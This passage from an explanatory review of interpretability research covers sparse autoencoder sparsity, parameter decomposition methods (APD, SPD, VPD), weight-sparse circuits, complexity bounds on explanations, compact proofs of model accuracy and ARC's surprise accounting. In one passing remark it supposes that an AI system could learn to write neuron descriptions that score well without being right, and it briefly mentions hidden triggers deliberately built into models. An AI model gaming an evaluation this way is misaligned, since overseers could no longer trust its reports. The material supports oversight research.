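Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a sparse autoencoder can mix correlated features when its L0, the average number of latents active at a time, is set too low. In their smallest toy model, an average of two out of five features were present at a time, and the first feature was positively correlated with the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned the five true features. With L0 set to 1.8, it moved away from them even though it started from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents took on a negative part of it instead.

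Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger model had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher who compared the two by sparsity and reconstruction would reject the correct dictionary. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so small adjustments during training lead away from it.

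Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. Setting it too low affected every latent. Starting training at an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 recovered the true features, but starting at 2 and raising it to 11 left many latents wrong.

No one knows the true L0 of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by measuring how similar the decoder's directions are, because mixing the same features into many latents makes their directions more alike. In the toy model, similarity was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents per task performed best at about the same L0, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

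The figure of 200 is less certain than the toy results. Some of the similarity curves have a broad, flat minimum, and the classification tasks test for concepts that people chose. The toy models also assume that every feature is a direction perpendicular to the others. But the agreement between two different measures suggests that many autoencoders in use are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say description length would not settle this, because it can only be used to compare autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction errors, and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error.

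### Decomposing the parameters

Even a perfect dictionary describes what a network represents, not how it computes one representation from another. The network's parameters do the computing, and parameter decomposition tries to divide them into parts that each do one job. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method called APD that trains for three properties at once:

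- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's parameters. The loss is the mean squared difference between their sum and the originals.
- Minimality: few components are needed for any one input. APD estimates which k components matter most, runs the network with only those, and penalises any difference from the original output.
- Simplicity: each component does as little as possible. The loss penalises components that spread over many layers or have a high rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction and writes a single direction, and higher ranks combine several such operations.

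Braun and colleagues point out that this kind of faithfulness is stricter than matching outputs. But it applies only to the full set of components, so the few components that explain a particular input have to pass a separate test.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces SPD, which divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and no longer needs a value for k. For each input, a small network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. Another loss pushes g towards 0. A subcomponent can therefore count as unimportant only if the output stays about the same when it is partly or completely removed, alongside random removals of the others.

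Decomposition methods can be tested on toy models for which the right answer is known. One such model compresses five inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. Each column of its weight matrix matters only when the corresponding input is present, so the right decomposition has one component per column. The table compares the components each method found with the true columns, and a perfect result would be 1 throughout.

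| Toy model | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions, but APD's components were 7% to 11% too short. SPD also succeeded on a version of the model with an added layer that passes the two numbers on unchanged, while APD failed. SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available for that layer, the fewest that could add up to it.

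The two methods gave different results on a harder toy model, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Both split the neurons' input weights into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the output weights into roughly 100 parts, while SPD kept them as one block that nearly every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because its value of k was badly chosen. However, they were unsure beforehand of the right answer for the output weights, so this model is a weaker test of SPD than the models with known columns. The results do show that two decompositions can both be sparse and reproduce the outputs well while dividing the same weights in incompatible ways.

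When the minimality loss was too weak, a single input activated many subcomponents. When it was too strong, SPD also split the outgoing block into roughly one part per function, and the reconstruction got worse. The pressure for fewer active parts produced a division that the researchers believe is not in the network, much as a low L0 does in an autoencoder.

### Parameter decomposition in language models

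*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 using only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the directions of one or two of them in the original network greatly reduced the probability of the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other. This is good evidence that the directions matter for those facts, since the intervention was on the network itself.

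They also warn that a short decomposition can be false if the data exercise only a small part of the network, because training can then write new computation into the unused part. The new circuit may be smaller than the original and give the same output, so the minimality loss rewards it. They discourage this by replacing only some of the layers at a time, so that the new parts have to work alongside original ones.

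*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which someone invents a separate component for every training input, each built to give the right output for that input, plus one more to make the components sum to the network's parameters. Each input would need just one component, and every output would match. But the components would form a lookup table that someone could make without examining the network's internals.

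VPD rules this out with a stricter test. Besides removing unimportant subcomponents at random, it searches for the combination of partial removals that damages the output most. The lookup table fails this test because switching on some of the components for other inputs would corrupt the output. VPD's training loss has five terms. Two penalise changes in the output under random and worst-case removals. A third penalises the importance values, and a fourth penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which discourages merging unrelated functions into one subcomponent. The last keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

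When VPD was applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, with an average of 205 active per token. The next table shows the model's loss when predicting text with different parts switched on (lower is better). The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
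|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each subcomponent, scaled randomly between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The shorter the description, the worse it reproduces the model. The loss also depends on what happens to the unimportant parts. With the same list of important parts, leaving the rest partly on gives a loss of 2.84, and removing them completely gives 2.94.

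In the much harsher worst-case test, a 20-step search for damaging removals made the output differ from the original's by 0.83, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The difference was 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of parts that the description omits as unimportant can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition should be more robust than this, but not perfectly so. An adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference that almost never matter, and omitting them makes the description much shorter while only slightly reducing its predictive power.

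VPD seems to resist splitting. Transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using sparse latents, used more latents when given larger dictionaries. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half as many available as in the main experiment or four times as many. It also reproduced the model better than transcoders at equal sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained for the same objective.

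VPD's description is also short only in a limited sense, because it lists the parameters that matter for a token without explaining how they interact in the network's nonlinear steps. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of this list a proxy for the length of a description of the computation, and say there is still no principled measure of how simple a component is.

### Small circuits

Researchers commonly judge a circuit by three criteria. It is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when everything outside it is disabled, complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing else.

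A backup mechanism can make completeness and minimality conflict. Suppose a network has two identical units that detect an opening quotation mark, and it predicts a closing mark if either is active. Each unit alone is a faithful circuit, and no smaller circuit is faithful, so the behaviour has two equally small circuits. Neither is complete, because removing its one unit breaks the circuit but leaves the network working. The complete circuit contains both units, but it fails a simple test of minimality because removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction.

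The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour depends on how the rest of the network is disabled. If a unit always outputs 3 and later steps rely on that value, setting the output to zero breaks the behaviour, so the circuit must include the unit. Replacing the output with its average leaves it at 3, so the circuit can omit the unit.

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task to a required standard. They disabled the parts outside the circuit by fixing their activations at their average values. At any given standard, circuits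 in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar overall ability. Including more connections could make a circuit as accurate as desired.

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, then copies the quote type to the end of the string. Disabling everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and disabling only the circuits severely damaged it. The second result is evidence against a complete backup elsewhere in the network, but there could still be alternative circuits that share some of the same nodes.

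A circuit for closing nested lists passed a harder test. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. Gao and colleagues found that the full model makes this mistake. The circuit therefore predicted a failure on unfamiliar inputs, which a points system that merely matched the outputs would have given no reason to expect. This is strong evidence of explanatory faithfulness for that behaviour.

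The accounts still apply mainly to the tasks studied. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

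As with adversarial training, the explanations became shorter because the network had changed. A 9-connection circuit in a sparse model is not evidence that an ordinary model closes strings the same way. But the bracket mistake also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability, which hints at a shared mechanism. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results from training a sparse model to match an existing ordinary model layer by layer, which could make the sparse model's circuits informative about the ordinary one.

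### Whether networks contain short algorithms

All these methods assume that a trained network's internals have a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a version of this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people could understand the important things networks do if they had the right explanations. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues make the narrower assumption that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input.

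The narrower assumption has some support. Most of VPD's subcomponents are inactive on any given token, and the sparse networks' circuits are small and make correct predictions. But a description can be short for each input without being short for the whole network. Each of VPD's subcomponents consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. The 205 active on a typical token contain less than 3% as many numbers as the weight matrices, which contain 28 million. All 10,000 subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million. A model that has memorised many unrelated facts may have no overall description much shorter than a list of them.

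Some structure may also be hard to divide into simple parts. The outgoing weights in the toy model with 100 functions form a block that nearly every input uses, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that language models represent some concepts as circles rather than single directions. Gao and colleagues also found that making the weights sparser reduced a model's ability when the total number of parameters was held fixed. Larger models eased this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

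The 16-fold difference in circuit size is a reason to be cautious about explaining ordinary networks with small circuits. If performing a task to a given standard requires a large circuit in such a network, any much smaller circuit offered as an explanation must either perform worse or describe a different mechanism.

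## What can be proved about length and faithfulness

Experiments compare particular explanations of particular models, whereas a proof can cover every possible explanation of a model, or every input to it. But a proof requires exact definitions of length and faithfulness, and its result depends heavily on those definitions.

### A limit on simpler explanations

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model and its explanation as functions that each give an output for every input. It measures the complexity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on every input. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages.

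Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if an explanation g is simpler than the model f, so that K(g) is less than K(f), then g must differ from f on at least one input. To prove this, suppose they agree on every input. The shortest program for g then also computes f, so K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. (Rao's statement requires the gap to exceed a constant, but the proof works without it.)

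The theorem is correct, but it limits only behavioural faithfulness, because K(f) measures the complexity of the function and not of the network. A network with a million parameters might compute whether a string of 100 bits contains an odd number of ones. The explanation "Count the ones and see whether the total is odd" is far shorter than a list of the parameters, and it is right for every string. It computes the same function as the network, so the two have the same Kolmogorov complexity and the theorem doesn't apply. The loan network and the points system also have the same complexity over the sixteen possible applicants, although the points system uses fewer numbers and gets the network's steps wrong.

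The theorem is also hard to apply to a real network, because no algorithm can compute K for every function. Finding a short program shows that K is no larger than the program's length, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter one. The theorem covers only explanations that predict an output for every input, which excludes importance scores and rules that apply only to some cases.

### How much error is unavoidable

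The theorem guarantees at least one wrong input, but there may be only one. Suppose a model reads 100-bit strings and answers "yes" to all of them except one randomly chosen password. A description that leaves out the password is about 100 bits shorter than a complete one and is wrong for one string in 2¹⁰⁰. This error is negligible for most purposes, but someone checking the model for a hidden trigger is looking for that string.

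Rao also shows that the worst-case error is at least the smallest distance between the model's output on some input and any other possible output. If the outputs are 0 and 1, this bound is 1, and a single mistake reaches it. If outputs can take any value in a range, the distance can be as small as we like, so the bound is zero.

A further claim is that every simpler explanation has an average error above zero. For a finite set of inputs, this holds if every input has some chance of occurring, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits. A model answers "no" to every string that starts with 0, and its answers to the 524,288 strings that start with 1 look random. An exact description of the model takes about 524,288 bits, because random answers can't be compressed. If strings that start with 1 never occur, the much shorter explanation "always no" has an average error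 of zero.

Rao's proof for this case replaces the model with a simpler function that agrees with it on the inputs that occur. It then assumes that adding corrections for the other inputs would still give a description shorter than K(f), but the corrections may take as many bits as the replacement saved. This gap matters in practice for image classifiers, because nearly all possible pixel grids look like static and never occur as photographs, yet K(f) covers the classifier's behaviour on all of them. An explanation could therefore be much simpler than the classifier and still match it on every photograph.

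Rao's conclusion about regulation has the same weakness. Rao argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error at once, because the unavoidable error grows with the model's complexity. But the lower bound on error depends on the distance between outputs, not on the model's complexity. A model with a million passwords is much more complex than a model with one, but the explanation "always yes" would still almost never be wrong about it.

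For some models, though, every explanation much shorter than the model has a high average error. Rao considers a function that assigns a random yes-or-no answer to each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of up to k bits, and each has a tiny chance of matching at least three quarters of the answers. If k is small enough, almost certainly none of them does, so every explanation of that length is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao states this for k up to nearly 2ⁿ, but the argument supports it only up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ. A program that stores the first 60% of the answers and outputs "yes" for the rest is below Rao's limit but wrong on only about 20% of inputs.

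### How length grows as the error shrinks

Most useful models are less erratic than a random function. Rao considers models that take d numbers between 0 and 1, and whose outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. One way to describe such a model is to divide the input space into a grid and record the output at the centre of each cell. With m cells along each side, the error is at most L√d/(2m).

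If L is 1 and the error must be at most 0.1, a model with two inputs needs 8 cells along each side, or 64 in total. A model with ten inputs needs 16 along each side, or more than a trillion in total. Halving the error multiplies the number of cells by about 4 for two inputs and by about 1,000 for ten.

An explanation of the length given by these figures is always enough, but a shorter one may be too. For example, the model f = x₁ meets the same condition with any number of inputs, and its explanation fits on one line. Rao offers a lower bound to show that exponential growth with d is unavoidable. But when rearranged, the bound requires only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits for an error of δ, which grows in proportion to d. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 33 bits. The bound also can't hold for every such model, since a constant function meets the condition and has a short, exact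 description.

A different counting argument does give exponential growth for the hardest models. If the space is divided into N cells, with either a small peak or a small dip at the centre of each, there are 2ᴺ possible models. An explanation whose error is smaller than the height of the peaks must correctly distinguish peak from dip in every cell, so no two of these models can share an explanation, and most need about N bits. With L = 1, ten inputs and five cells along each side, the peaks can be 0.1 high and N is about 9.8 million. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't guarantee a short explanation, though a trained network may be far simpler than these models.

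Explanations can be shorter if they cover fewer inputs. Rao points out that if data with 1,000 features lie on a 10-dimensional surface, the number of cells grows with the tenth power of 1/δ instead of the thousandth. Within a distance of δ/L from one input, the output changes by at most δ, so a single number predicts it to within δ. That number is a short and behaviourally faithful explanation, but it mentions no features. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao claims that the length need only grow with the logarithm of the radius. The proof relies on a program that returns the right value for each small region without storing the values, which is not possible for most models.

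### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

None of these bounds helps anyone check a particular explanation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) checks an explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof or a higher bound.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models are right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. They found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to most.

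Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy low, but it can't make the guarantee false. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations the program carries out.

The longest proof runs the model on every sequence and needs no explanation. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. Checking half the sequences takes half the computation and guarantees an accuracy of about 50%, so an explanation is useful if it gives a better trade-off between computation and guaranteed accuracy.

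The next proof in the table checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the sequence 5, 9, 30, 12, for example, it checks sequences made from 30, 12 and 5 and sequences made from 30, 12 and 9. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all of these, it is right on the original. Shorter proofs examine the parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for each. The last column counts the quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were true.

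| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Check parts separately | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Check parts separately, combining worst cases naively | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Also approximate how attention is assigned | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
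| Use the cheapest checks for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

The direct path is the route by which the last number affects the output without passing through the attention head. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With as many operations as the second proof uses, the first method could check only about four sequences. Shortening the proof further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more.

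Understanding the model can also strengthen a proof's guarantee without making the proof longer. A naive proof may calculate the worst case for each part of the model separately, using 40 as the largest number for one part and 12 for another, although no sequence has both. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by finding quantities that barely vary and using their average where possible. This doubled the guarantee, from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same number of operations.

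One test of the link with faithfulness compared different models using proofs of the same length. These proofs replace the matrix that determines attention with a single direction representing the size of a number. On average, this direction is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, but the ratio varies between models. A higher ratio makes the replacement more faithful, and models with higher ratios tended to have tighter guarantees. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. The test covers only one task and one kind of simplification, but it varies faithfulness while holding length fixed, which few other experiments do.

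Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method optimises accuracy and simplicity directly, and that useful guarantees generally require an explanation of the model's mechanism. A short proof is not evidence of a faithful explanation by itself, since the shortest proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%. A short proof that also gives a tight bound is much better evidence, because a badly wrong explanation is unlikely to produce one. A poor guarantee is weaker evidence that an explanation is wrong, since a good explanation may also lead to one if no one knows how to bound what it leaves out.

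### What the length of a proof measures

In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross distinguishes compressing a network from compressing a proof about it. The proof replaces the work of running the network on every input, so its length depends on how much work each input or group of inputs takes. An explanation with more parameters than the network could still shorten the proof if only a few of those parameters matter for each input. The length includes only the time needed to check the proof, not the time researchers spent finding it.

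Savings of this kind matter more as the inputs get longer. By Gross's estimate, checking every sequence would take roughly as much compute as training GPT-4 if the task were to find the largest of 20 numbers instead of four. A proof can avoid this exponential growth by using only the fact that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and treating the rest as error.

Gross also sees proofs as a way to grade explanations written by AI systems. A plausible description of what a neuron does may be wrong, and an AI system could learn to write descriptions that score well without being right. Filan asks whether average accuracy is the right thing to prove if the worry is rare but terrible behaviour. Gross replies that these proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each, so it is easy to give dangerous cases more weight, although the resulting guarantee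 may be much weaker.

### How small errors compound

Once the main direction is removed, the rest of the matrix that determines attention appears to be mostly noise. This noise has almost no effect in practice, but a proof still has to show that. The remainder is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out would make the proof too long. Gross and colleagues needed to know the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product, because this limits how far the noise could shift attention from one number to another. The table gives the limits they obtained for one model.

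| Method | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them, then bound row differences | 5.67 |
| Use the product's largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Combine the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Bound row differences without multiplying any of them | 97 |
| Combine the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

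A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. The methods that need less computation assume that the direction in which one matrix produces the most error is also the direction that the next matrix stretches most. These directions don't line up in the trained model, but a proof has to allow for the possibility unless it shows that they don't. When the researchers replaced the limit of 5.67 with 97 and left the rest of the proof unchanged, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 0.635 to 0.293.

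The problem is worse in deeper networks. Suppose each layer can at most double an error but usually leaves it the same size. After 30 layers, the worst-case bound is about a billion times the original error, even if the actual error hasn't grown.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why errors don't compound. If so, a short explanation of the network could correctly leave out the noise, but there would be no short proof that leaving it out was correct.

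They also checked how random the noise was. When they replaced the entries of the four matrices with random values of a similar size, the largest difference was usually about 1.31. The real value, 1.85, was about four standard deviations higher. The errors were also larger for larger numbers, so what looks like noise may have some structure. They suggest that the errors grow because the largest number in a sequence tends to be further ahead of the others when it is high, so training does less to remove the noise there.

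### Proofs for other networks

Proofs have helped judge between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) is about small networks that learn to combine two elements of a group. In the main example, the elements are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the network predicts the result of doing one rearrangement after another. Two earlier studies had given different explanations of how such networks work.

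Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a symmetry that both studies had missed. The score a network gives to a possible answer depends approximately on how that answer differs from the correct one, not on which two rearrangements the network was asked to combine. In their proof, they construct an idealised network with exact symmetry and calculate how much higher it scores the right answer than any other. They then bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the gap in the ideal scores is too large for these differences to close, the real network must also give the right answer.

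This took a third of the time needed to check every pair and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete or the limits on error too loose. The researchers couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which is a good reason to prefer the new one, although someone might find a better way to turn the old ones into proofs.

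*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the approach to networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face. Each unit in a network's nonlinear layer contributes one term to a sum that approximates the area under a curve. Checking the layer on every input takes a number of operations proportional to the inputs times the parameters. Knowing what the sum approximates makes it possible to aim for a bound that can be computed in a number of operations proportional to the inputs plus the parameters. For 10,000 inputs and 100,000 parameters, that would be about 110,000 operations instead of a billion.

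In all of this work, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with a single set of latents. The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. The error after each layer is at most the previous error times the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, plus any new error the layer introduces.

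Some of the new error arises because features interact. For example, the job-and-savings unit in the loan network outputs 0 for a job alone, 0 for savings alone and 1 for both together. Adding the separate effects of the two features would give 0. A description that lists the active features is therefore incomplete unless it also includes their interactions.

The researchers tested the guarantee on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It was useful for a single nonlinear layer but not for the whole model. They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. The strongest feature's share of the total input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the activations. In one layer, they kept only the strongest feature for each neuron and token. This preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder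 recovered when trained with the penalty, compared with 10% without it.

The network was the same throughout, so the simpler account here came from choosing a better description rather than changing the model. But a stronger penalty halved the crosscoder's fidelity in that layer, and fidelity fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. As of June 2026, this method could not provide a useful guarantee for a complete language model, even a small one.

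### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, funded the work on proofs about a model that finds the largest of four numbers. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) nevertheless argues that proofs are too strict for large networks, because they must account for every possible interaction between the parts, including those that don't matter.

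ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead, in which we assume there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. No one has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for example, but this is the natural estimate if we know of no pattern in them. Finding a pattern would change the estimate. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation produced estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But unlike a proof, an estimate can be wrong if the explanation misses important structure.

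To measure how much such an explanation explains, ARC adds two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour.

The first quantity is how unlikely the coincidences that the explanation points out are. The second is how unlikely the behaviour would still be if we knew only the explanation. They correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but unlike those, they have the same unit, so we can add them.

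ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each with seven gates that compute AND or OR. NOT gates reverse some of the signals, and a final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
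| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate with two random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each TRUE output falls to log₂(4/3) bits, or about 0.415.

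The next explanation relates each signal in the top half to the matching signal in the bottom half. At the first layer of gates, exactly one signal in each pair passes through a NOT gate. At later layers, either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so specifying this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78. The surprise left in the outputs falls by 15.08 bits, only 0.08 bits more than the pattern adds.

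The last explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half therefore always gives the opposite of the top half, because "not both" means the same as "at least one is not". One of the halves must be TRUE, so this explanation also proves that the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

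If someone chose the gates at random, the chance of getting the whole pattern would be 1 in 2²³, or about one in 8 million. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and constructing the bottom half to be its opposite, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with a lower total surprise. By the same approach, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised a list of facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

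### Why the shortest description of the outputs is not an explanation

Surprise accounting resembles the principle of minimum description length, which selects the model that gives the shortest description of some data, but the two lead to different answers for this circuit. For minimum description length, the data would be the 256 inputs and the outputs, which are all TRUE. The shortest description is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, or, if it must use gates, one that computes "the first input or not the first input".

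That circuit reproduces every output, so it has perfect behavioural faithfulness. But it doesn't explain why the original circuit, with its 15 gates and two halves, always gives the same answer. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture the reason either, because both circuits compute the same simple function. Surprise accounting takes the original circuit as given and counts only patterns that are in it. Stating that the output is always TRUE would not reduce the total, because it doesn't identify anything in the circuit that makes this behaviour less surprising.

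Surprise accounting has its own weakness, because the number of bits we count for a pattern depends on what we would have expected without it. The figures in the table depend on the assumption that AND and OR are equally common and that half the signals pass through a NOT gate. These frequencies describe the reference class, the set of circuits with which we compare this one. If 90% of the circuits in that class ended in an OR gate, we would count 0.15 bits for the final OR instead of 1.

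The choice can change how the explanations rank. If only 30% of signals passed through a NOT gate, the pattern of NOT gates would take 15.5 bits instead of 15. With everything else unchanged, the third explanation would total 107.7 bits and rank below the second, at 107.25. The fourth would still have the lowest total by a wide margin.

The method's developers accept that there is no single correct reference class. They want to allow explanations that use different reference classes, combine several, or even rely on subjective ones that don't correspond to precise probabilities. They also acknowledge that much of the accounting is still informal. Large differences, such as the one between 107 and 23 bits, can remain when the assumptions change, but a difference of a fraction of a bit means little.

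In 2024, ARC had only a plan for real networks. Researchers would set up an explanation with adjustable parameters, and an algorithm would tune them to minimise the total surprise as the network trained. Following the training would also help account for any hidden behaviour someone had deliberately built in. Explaining a large network this way is much harder than explaining a circuit whose designer knows the answer.

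### How much noise an interpretation has to explain

A proof must bound the noise that training leaves in a network, while a heuristic explanation may assume the noise averages out. Neither approach settles whether a good interpretation must account for all of it.

Very simple explanations and complete ones are both unreasonable. A simple program that predicts each word from the two or three before it can account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained language model and an advanced one, but nobody would call it an explanation of the advanced model. A complete explanation of the network would have to include the effects of mislabelled examples, the particular sample of data, the random starting weights and the order of training. Much of this would be different if someone trained the network again.

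An interpretation that compromises by explaining only what improves the network's performance may still have to cover many memorised training examples. Networks can use spare capacity to memorise individual examples, and each memory improves performance slightly on the training data. Measuring performance on separate test data excludes many of these memories, but not all. A quotation that appears on a few dozen web pages may be in both the training data and the test data, so memorising it improves performance on both. Listing every such quotation would make the interpretation very long without making it much more useful.

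Since there is no natural place to stop, researchers should state how precise an interpretation is. One way is to find the point in training at which the network performed as well as the explanation does. Researchers can then check whether the mechanism they describe was already present by then. Bushnaq and colleagues gave such figures by comparing the loss of their decomposed language model with the original model's loss at earlier stages of training. The loss alone doesn't show which behaviours the remaining difference affects.

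## The length of the explanations that language models write about themselves

Researchers call a language model's explanation of its own answer a self-explanation. Length works differently here than in an attribution map or a rule, because the model writes the explanation of itself, and no search procedure has checked that the factors it left out were unimportant. Readers can also request an explanation of any length, and a long enough one will mention the real cause of the answer along with everything else. If the model writes the explanation before it answers, the explanation can influence the answer, so changing its length may change the behaviour it is meant to explain.

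### Naming every word

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of length in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*. They used a test that inserts one adjective or adverb into a question and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the inserted word mattered, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

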